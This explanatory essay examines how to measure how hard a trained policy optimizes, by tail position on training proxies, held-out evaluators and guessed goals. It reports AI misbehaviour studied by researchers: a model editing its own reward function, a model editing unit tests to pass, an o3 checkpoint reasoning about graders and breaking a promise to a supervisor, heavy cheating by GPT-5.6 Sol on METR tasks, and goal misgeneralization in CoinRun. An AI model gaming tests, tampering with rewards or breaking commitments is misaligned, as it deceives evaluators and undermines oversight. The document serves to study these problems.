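Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce agents that primarily value reward. A note added to his essay in 2023 limits its scope to *model-free policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

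Critics reply that this limit doesn't protect the claim. A simple outer algorithm such as PPO can train a network that learns to plan toward reward internally, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us what the trained network does. Critics also object that the limit excludes important systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead explicitly.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, has since given up one of his arguments. He had expected that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before a system knew what reward was. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training.

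He also argues that most of what people call reward hacking doesn't show that a model values the reward signal. A model that hardcodes the expected answers to unit tests has found an unintended way to satisfy a specification, which he calls *specification gaming*. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a Claude model had opportunities to edit its own reward function and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment tests only tampering. A model could choose ordinary actions because they earn reward without ever editing the reward function, and TurnTrout grants that no reliable test exists for this motivation.

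An action's position in the tail doesn't show which kind of policy produced it. A policy with good coding habits, one that hardcodes test answers, and one that wants reward for its own sake can all submit patches that pass, with the same number of bits.

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models now write about reward in their reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced the model o3, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its outputs would be graded or monitored, even in some environments where its reasoning stayed about the same length. It also searched its files for a grader more often. In one test, it wrote about maximizing "final reward".

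Reasoning that mentions reward or graders has several possible readings. TurnTrout lists four: loose language for doing well, imitation of how people write about AI, a view of reward as a means to something else, and a real desire for reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise could not tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions. The absence of such text is also ambiguous. In a test about falsifying logs, the text appeared in 54.9% of samples late in the training run and in 2.7% of samples from the deployed model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

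Anthropic's 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's tendency to reason about grading, which seems to have only modest effects on its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites another finding from that card, that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The paper also cites Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed behavior and lowered the training reward.

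Their experiment changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its actions change to match. They write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority, for example the company's leadership, wants the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the model tracks the grader, each copy's behavior should shift toward what the grader rewards in the documents it was trained on.

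The second authority is necessary because, in early trials with documents about a single authority, models trained to please one authority often inferred its wishes from those of another. A model that wants to please users might also start using single quotes in its code because it assumes that graders reward what users like. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

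The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run, using neutral choices of coding style such as single or double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

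A test with higher stakes gave the clearest result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

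Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded the model for passing unit tests, and it had learned to cheat by editing them. On one style choice, its average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the unmodified one.

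These results count against the view that reward instills only habits, because the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. But the results don't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task, and it didn't tamper with the reward. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The evidence for the rise over training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

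The experiment helps distinguish a policy that follows the grader from one that follows the developers, which an action's tail position on the training reward can't do. The two policies take the same actions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Their actions differ only when the policy's beliefs about the grader change.

### Two proxies and three ways to exploit them

Even when the observer has the right proxy, the same policy-shaping pressure can produce very different tail positions depending on where the proxy's errors are. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, built a model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs, a true reward and two flawed proxies. The last two columns add each output's tail position.

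| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Bits on A | Bits on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 7.6 | 0 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B's big error is on a, which is both the most common output and the worst.

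Wahi compares three ways of optimizing. Training uses the exact best policy for the penalized objective, with the penalty weight lowered step by step to 1/20. Selection uses best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws. Conditioning, which stands in for rewriting a prompt, varies a single parameter within a limited range, shifting probability toward d and e in one direction and toward a in the other. Random draws from the reference have an average true reward of 0.309.

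Under proxy A, training first raises the true reward to about 0.67, mostly by favoring c, and then lowers it to 0.40 as it shifts toward d and e. Selection peaks at a true reward of 0.68 with eight draws. With 100 draws, the true reward is 0.29, worse than a random draw, and with 4,096 draws, selection returns e almost every time, for a true reward of 0.10. Conditioning ends at 0.60 because its setting reaches its limit before e can dominate.

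Under proxy B, that limit gives no protection. Turning the dial the other way puts most of the probability on action a, which raises the proxy reward to 0.87 but drops the true reward to 0.04. Training and selection also lower the true reward from the start, and just two draws cut it to 0.18.

An action's position in the proxy's tail can be misleading. A policy that perfectly maximizes proxy A always outputs e, at 7.6 bits, while one that perfectly maximizes proxy B always outputs a, at only 1 bit, because half of all reference draws are also a. The second policy has the lower true reward, yet it looks as if it has barely optimized. An action's rank on a proxy can't exceed the rarity of the action it scores highest, so an exploit that was already common before training gets few bits.

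Distance from the reference can mislead in the same way. In a second example, Wahi starts with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. One policy moves slightly toward the overrated output, and another moves a long way toward a different output. The second policy exploits the error less, although its KL divergence is more than twenty times larger.

The model doesn't estimate how often real systems behave like this. Its training curve is a formula that leaves out how neural networks learn, and real prompts don't have a single adjustable setting. But Wahi also reports a production case in which changing a prompt raised the share of the system's explanations that passed an AI judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system's precision at finding defects had not improved.

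### Getting hold of the training reward

Ranking actions this way requires the training reward, which outsiders usually don't have. In the training section of its *System Card* for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the kinds of data and says that the model underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but gives no reward function. An outsider who uses a public reward model instead is ranking actions by a guess at the training reward.

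Rewards also tend to have several parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a reward that combined accuracy and format. Suppose that half of the reference answers are correct, 80% are well formatted, and the two are independent. Correct, well-formatted answers get the highest reward and make up 40% of the reference answers, so their tail position is 40%, or 1.3 bits. A correct but badly formatted answer has 1 bit if accuracy carries more weight, but only 0.15 bits if format does. An observer who knows both parts but not their weights can therefore still get the position wrong.

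Some changes to the reward don't affect how answers rank. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, which keeps them in the same order.

Kwa and colleagues mention that developers often adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the divergence near a target, so a single published weight may not describe the run. Some developers also periodically reset the reference to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that $k$ rounds of training with these resets have roughly the same optimum as one round with the weight divided by $k$. In the normal example, four rounds at a weight of 1 end four standard deviations up, about 15 bits into the tail of the original reference, although each round moves the policy only 2.7 bits from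 that round's starting point. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower weight gave similar scores on the reward model, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so two policies with similar positions on the proxy can differ in quality.

Developers may also fix the reward model once a policy starts to exploit it, but behavior that the old version rewarded can persist. The resulting actions would rank high on the old reward and low on the new one, and an observer with only the final version could not tell where they came from.

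## Ranking actions by an evaluator kept out of training

The training reward tends to overrate a policy's actions, because best-of-n and training both favor actions partly for being overrated by the reward model. A held-out evaluator is not used in either process, so if its errors are independent of the reward model's, they would not systematically favor the same actions. In the table of sixteen patches, the reviewer is the held-out evaluator, and patch F drops from 4 bits on the reward model to 2 bits on the reviewer's ratings.

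### When two evaluators share their errors

Any evaluator built after training ended counts as held out, as long as nobody used it to select the actions it ranks. But it is a useful check only if its mistakes also differ from the proxy's, which is much harder to establish.

In a made-up example, the proxy score is an action's true value plus an error, and the evaluator's score is the same true value plus another error. The true value and both errors are normally distributed with the same spread. Out of 1,000 actions, the one with the highest proxy score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, or 10.7 bits. Half of the proxy's variance is error, so its correlation with true value is 0.71, and the selected action averages 2.29 standard deviations above the mean on true value, or 6.5 bits. Where it falls in the evaluator's distribution depends on how the two errors are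 related.

| Correlation between the two errors | Winner's average on the evaluator, in standard deviations | Bits at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 10.7 |

The winner's true value is the same in all three rows. With unrelated errors, the evaluator ranks the winner too low because of its own noise. With identical errors, it reproduces the proxy's ranking and adds no information. The middle row comes close to the true 6.5 bits only because the shared error happens to offset the noise.

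Agreement between the two scores doesn't show which row applies. In the middle row the scores have a correlation of 0.75, but two evaluators that are more accurate and have unrelated errors could have the same correlation.

Shared training data can cause reward models to share errors. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, any reward model trained on their choices can learn to overrate length. A shared base model can also cause shared errors, because developers usually build a reward model by giving a pretrained language model a new output and training it further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models start with a bias toward words about agency, and the Gemma-based models start with a bias toward words about communion, meaning closeness to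 other people. These biases fade as the models train on more preference data.

They don't always disappear, though. In one series of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model. The study covers only two kinds of value and two base models, so it doesn't show how many other biases survive. Even so, an observer who wants an independent evaluator should look for one with a different base model as well as different data.

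### A gold reward model in place of people

People who didn't supply the training labels would be a natural held-out evaluator for a chatbot, but collecting many thousands of human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a cheaper substitute, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that they called the "gold" model. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for validation.

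They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the policy's gold score. Some runs used best-of-n, and others used reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold model isn't strictly held out, since its labels trained the proxies, but the researchers didn't optimize any policy directly against its scores. Its errors don't matter here because its score counts as the true value in this experiment.

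The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, measured with natural logarithms. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of the later decline. The decline gets weaker as the proxy gets larger.

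The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the gold score peaked at 50 draws, the formula predicts that it would return to the reference average at about 340,000 draws. Between those points, the winner would move from about 6 bits to about 18 bits on the proxy, while its gold score kept falling.

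The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The winner of 60,000 draws is about 16 bits into the tail of the proxy score. That is much farther than the winners of Gui and colleagues' pools of 32 and 256 answers, which may be one reason why declines were rarer in their data.

As divergence grew, reinforcement learning both improved and damaged the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike at the same proxy score. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization methods, which supports measuring optimization by position on a score instead.

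Policy size had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence. The amount of proxy training data had a large effect, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the decline, because it never makes the average gold score fall. Gao and colleagues suspect extremal Goodhart instead. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this explanation separately.

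"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, which is a limit of using a gold model. Its gold model and proxies all use OpenAI's GPT-3 architecture. It may be easier for a proxy to imitate a larger model with the same architecture than to imitate human judgment, in which case the experiment would understate overoptimization.

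Developers can delay the decline by periodically collecting new labels and retraining the proxy. If the constants stay the same across rounds, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. But once developers train on the evaluator's judgments of the policy's latest answers, those judgments no longer provide an outside check.

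### How preference data limits the gain

The 2022 formulas don't say how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias addressed this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. A given prompt makes only a fraction $p$ of all possible responses relevant. If the policy's divergence is at most $K$, its average gain in gold reward is at most

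$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ follows from the divergence between a bell curve and a shifted copy of it, which is $\mu^2/2$ for a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations. A divergence of $K$ thus allows a shift of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The part with $M$ follows from the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the data contains no information about any other response. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$ responses.

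With $p$ at 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 limit it to about 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The data becomes the tighter limit once best-of-n uses more than about 34 draws (5 bits on the proxy) with 600 comparisons, or about 16,000 draws (14 bits) with 300,000. Past that point, a more extreme position on the proxy can't raise the limit on the gold reward.

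The theory predicts that the gold score will plateau, but in the 2022 experiment it declined. If the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, then a policy's average proxy reward always equals its average gold reward, and optimizing the proxy can't make the policy worse. A shortage of data alone can therefore only stop progress, and for the gold score to fall, the proxy must also estimate gold reward incorrectly from the data it has.

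The gold model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, so unlike in 2022 they didn't share a base model. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any number of draws.

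A curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, fit these peaks well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the $\log M$ curve fit slightly better than the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve. The results for the larger proxies with noiseless labels favor $\sqrt{\log M}$. The results for the smallest proxy show that returns to data diminish quickly, but they hardly settle the exact formula.

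The work doesn't include human preferences or actual policy training. It removes the worry about a shared base model but still uses one reward model's judgments as ground truth.

### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model is easy to exploit, developers can train several and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

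The choice of scoring function changes which action ranks higher. Suppose four of the five models give one patch 9 points and the fifth gives it 2, while all five give a second patch 7. The mean ranks the first patch higher, at 7.6 against 7. Using the lowest score ranks the second patch higher, at 7 against 2, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean, at 7 against about 3.7. Both cautious rules penalize actions on which the models disagree.

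In the experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, provided the true score. The proxies had up to 1.3 billion parameters, and in some runs a quarter of their training labels were wrong. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 draws, the true score did not fall under either cautious rule, but it fell under the mean in the runs with wrong labels. Under PPO, the cautious rules made the decline smaller, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

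Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the action, and models that share a base model and training data may all overrate it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested this limit on human preference data, using ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onward and ensembles whose members differ only in later training. It found several real exploits that neither kind prevents. Disagreement among models with the same pretraining reflects the limited number of preference pairs, not what the base model failed to learn.

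Later methods mostly try to make ensembles use less computation or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several of them, including models that share one network but have separate output layers, and models that average the parameters of several reward models. Sharing most of a network saves computation, but it also makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes.

One of five ensemble members could be left out of training and used as the evaluator. Nobody would have optimized against that model, but it would share the others' data and pretraining, and probably many of their errors. Its ranking would therefore mostly reveal actions that exploit a single model's quirks.

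### Ten reward models and one question

Reward models that all do well on a benchmark can still rank actions very differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every possible single-token answer, where a token is a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. There were about 128,000 such answers for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones.

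Scoring every answer removes the sampling problem that usually makes far-out positions hard to measure. If every token is equally likely under the reference distribution, the top answer out of 128,000 is exactly 17 bits out. (A language model's own output distribution would give different positions, since it produces most tokens almost never.)

On a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, the top answer was "freedom". On a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, from the same developer, "freedom" wasn't in the top 20. The word therefore falls from 17 bits to less than 14, and perhaps much less. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" higher. Both placements of "freedom" held when Christian and colleagues restricted the rankings to tokens in both vocabularies.

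This difference fits the finding that Llama-based reward models lean toward agency and Gemma-based ones toward communion. Across all ten models, though, the base model explained only a little of the variation in agreement. Similarity in RewardBench position explained far more, and models with similar positions tended to rank tokens similarly.

All pairs of models showed some agreement. To compare this agreement with human opinion, the researchers also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia in answer to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ between two models was 0.55, so they agreed on the order of about 78% of item pairs.

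The human ranking came from a website where 12,515 people made 1.8 million comparisons between the same items. Its average $\tau$ with the models was only 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, the average $\tau$ was 0.19. People ranked "Universe" first, at about 13 bits, but its average rank across the models was 320th, at less than 5 bits. People ranked "Electronics" 78th, but its average rank across the models was 3,966th, below the middle.

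The models agree with one another more than they agree with people. Part of that agreement may come from shared errors. Most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, and the models tended to rank references to minority groups far below where people did. But the website's users saw pictures with the items and weren't a representative sample, so some of the gap may come from these differences.

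One-word answers are far from normal use, and a model that scores "freedom" highly may still grade code well. But the experiment does show that two respectable evaluators can rank the same action very differently. An observer who reports an action's position under "a held-out reward model" should name the model and preferably use more than one.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

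For code, developers can replace a reward model with automated tests. Tests don't depend on a pretrained network, but they check only what the people who wrote them thought to check, and a policy trained to pass them may learn to neglect everything else. A held-out test suite has the same blind spots as the one used in training. Project maintainers are a better check because they look at more than test results when deciding which patches to accept.

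METR made a comparison of this kind and found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers came from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the patch's main function. METR also had them review human-written patches to estimate how often maintainers reject acceptable work.

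Suppose that 60% of reference patches pass the tests, and that maintainers would merge half of those and nothing else. A patch that passes is then in the top 60% on the tests, or at 0.7 bits. A patch that maintainers would merge is in the top 30% on their decision, or at 1.7 bits. A patch that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject is at 0 bits on their decision, because every other patch does at least as well. Switching from the tests to the maintainers' decision reverses the result for half of the passing patches, but it moves each patch by less than two bits because both scores are pass/fail.

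The gap doesn't show that the agents exploited the tests. METR gave them no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor normally could, and warns against treating the result as a basic limit on their ability. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Comparing the gap before and after training against tests would give better evidence of whether exploitation occurred.

### How a rule about cheating changed a measurement

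The choice of scoring rule can matter even more when a policy does look for loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do on a set of software tasks, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

METR summarizes such tests as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if it breaks the rules or uses a loophole. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under that rule, and more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when those attempts were counted as successes.

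Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours but also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

These figures show the effect of changing the scoring rule, but they don't give an action's position in the tail. A time horizon summarizes success rates over tasks of different lengths and doesn't use a reference distribution of actions. To find a tail position, METR would need to sample many attempts at the same task from a reference model, score them under each rule, and calculate the share that did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt.

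In these figures, a successful exploit ranks with the best honest solutions if the evaluator accepts cheating and drops to the bottom if it rejects cheating. The evaluator also has to detect cheating, so any cheating that METR missed would still have counted as success under the rule that rejects it.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Held-out evaluators also sometimes reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

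OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which mainly concerns a related benchmark, explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. The tests can therefore fail a patch that solves the same problem in another way.

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The benchmark was therefore not fully held out for those models, even if their developers never used its tests as a reward.

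Together, the two faults can make memorization look like strong optimization. Suppose that 40% of reference patches for a problem are correct, but the tests accept only the original programmer's approach, which 5% of patches follow. A patch that passes is 4.3 bits into the tail, although a test that accepted every correct patch would put it at only 1.3 bits. A policy that remembers the original solution will pass every time and get 4.3 bits without searching, while a policy that finds an equally good solution of its own may get 0 bits.

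### Reading the two positions together

An action's position on the evaluator means little without an estimate of what its proxy position alone would predict. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, a single action with 10 bits on the proxy and 3 on the evaluator is not unusual. Evaluator positions should therefore count as "low" only when, over many actions, they are lower than the correlation predicts.

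Even then, each combination of high and low positions has several possible explanations. Scoring more actions helps rule out chance, and scoring unselected actions helps separate the effect of the policy from that of the selection rule. A second evaluator with a different base model and different data can expose shared errors. Sometimes people have to read the actions and the tests, as METR's maintainers and OpenAI's auditors did.

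| | High on the held-out evaluator | Low on the held-out evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **High on the training proxy** | The policy does the task well. Or the evaluator shares the proxy's errors and overrates the same actions. Or the policy saw the evaluator's problems in training. | The policy exploits errors in the proxy. Or selection on a noisy proxy picked a lucky action, with no exploitation by the policy. Or the evaluator is wrong, for example because its tests reject correct patches. |
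| **Low on the training proxy** | The policy learned what its designers wanted from something other than the proxy, such as its earlier training. Or the proxy underrates good actions of this kind. Or the policy pursues the evaluator's score, or remembers its answers. Or the observer tried many evaluators and reported the most favorable. | The policy barely optimizes. Or a penalty for leaving the reference holds it back. Or it exploits an error that was already common in the reference distribution, which limits its bits. Or it optimizes some third score very hard, as a policy that always submitted the shortest patch would. |

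## Ranking actions by a guess at what the policy is after

A policy that always submitted the shortest of the sixteen patches would come last on both the reward model's scores and the reviewer's ratings. To see how hard it optimizes, an observer would have to guess that it selects for short patches and rank the patches by length.

Training can leave a policy with a goal that nobody intended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find one object in a maze, then retrained them to find another. The networks still tended to choose objects that shared features with the first one, even when the second object lacked those features. An observer who ranked their choices only by the second reward would have missed this. Training on a single reward can also leave the policy's goal undetermined, because pursuing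 any of several goals may earn that reward equally well.

### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

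The researchers trained a network with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the run. In every training level, the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The character still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

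The reward was correct throughout, so this failure differs from exploiting a flawed proxy. Scoring runs by "reach the coin" or by "go right" gave the same top runs in all 100,000 training levels, and "go right" was apparently easier for the network to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment as an example of the problem.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained policy on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The policy got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained policy's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the character was jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

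When runs are scored by whether they reach the coin, the trained policy seems to barely optimize. It averages 0.50 bits, compared with 0.47 for the baseline. The reference distribution is the baseline's runs, pooled over all levels. A run that gets the coin is in the top 55.5% of that distribution, which is 0.85 bits, and a run that misses it has 0 bits.

"Go right" fits the behavior much better, but it was still a guess, and Langosco and colleagues considered a rival. The policy might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, they built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the character kept going right. (With no exceptions in 114 runs, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.)

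PPO trains two parts of the network together, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate peaked when the character was touching the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. An observer who guessed the policy's objective from the critic would have expected the character to stay at the wall, but it never did.

### Situations that separate two guesses

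Only situations where two candidate scores rank the actions differently can tell the candidates apart. To see why, let $\tau$ be an observed run and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two goals that the policy might have. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the run:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \tau)}{P(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R_1)}{P(\tau \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If both goals make the run equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is why 100,000 levels with the coin at the end gave no evidence about which goal the network had learned. One level with the coin moved can give strong evidence. Suppose a policy that goes right would pass the coin 19 times in 20, and a policy that seeks the coin would pass it once in 20. A single run past the coin multiplies the odds in favor of "go right" by 19, and a second run past it raises that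 factor to 361.

The same thing happens with tail positions. In each level of a made-up two-level example, one random run in 64 reaches the right end. In the level with the coin in the middle, one in four gets at least as far right as the coin, and one in eight touches it, which ends the run.

| Level | What the policy does | Bits on "go right" | Bits on "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Runs to the end | 6 | 6 |
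| Coin in the middle | Runs past the coin to the end | 6 | 0 |
| Coin in the middle | Stops at the coin | 2 | 3 |

In the level with the coin at the end, the policy gets 6 bits on both scores whichever goal it has. When the coin is in the middle, each goal leads to a different run. The policy that seeks the coin then gets only 3 bits on its own goal, because random play often finds a coin in the middle. An observer should therefore compare a policy's bits with the most the level allows.

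We can tell which of two scores a maximizer follows only if the scores disagree about which action is best. In the level with the coin at the end, "go right" ranks a run that fails halfway above one that fails at the start, while "reach the coin" ranks them equally. That difference doesn't help us test a policy that always finishes the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the rule for training. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never discourages the proxy goal.

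An observer can sometimes learn from levels that training can't use. Suppose touching the coin didn't end the run and the coin lay on the only path to the right-hand end. Every policy that went as far right as possible would collect the coin, so the level would be non-distinguishing in their sense. But if a policy collected the coin and stopped there, an observer could tell that it wasn't trying to reach the right-hand end.

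### How rare exceptions get lost in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when a few levels have moved coins, even though the reward then favors the right goal. Suppose a policy's return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can settle on this policy whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. With one distinguishing level in 100, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

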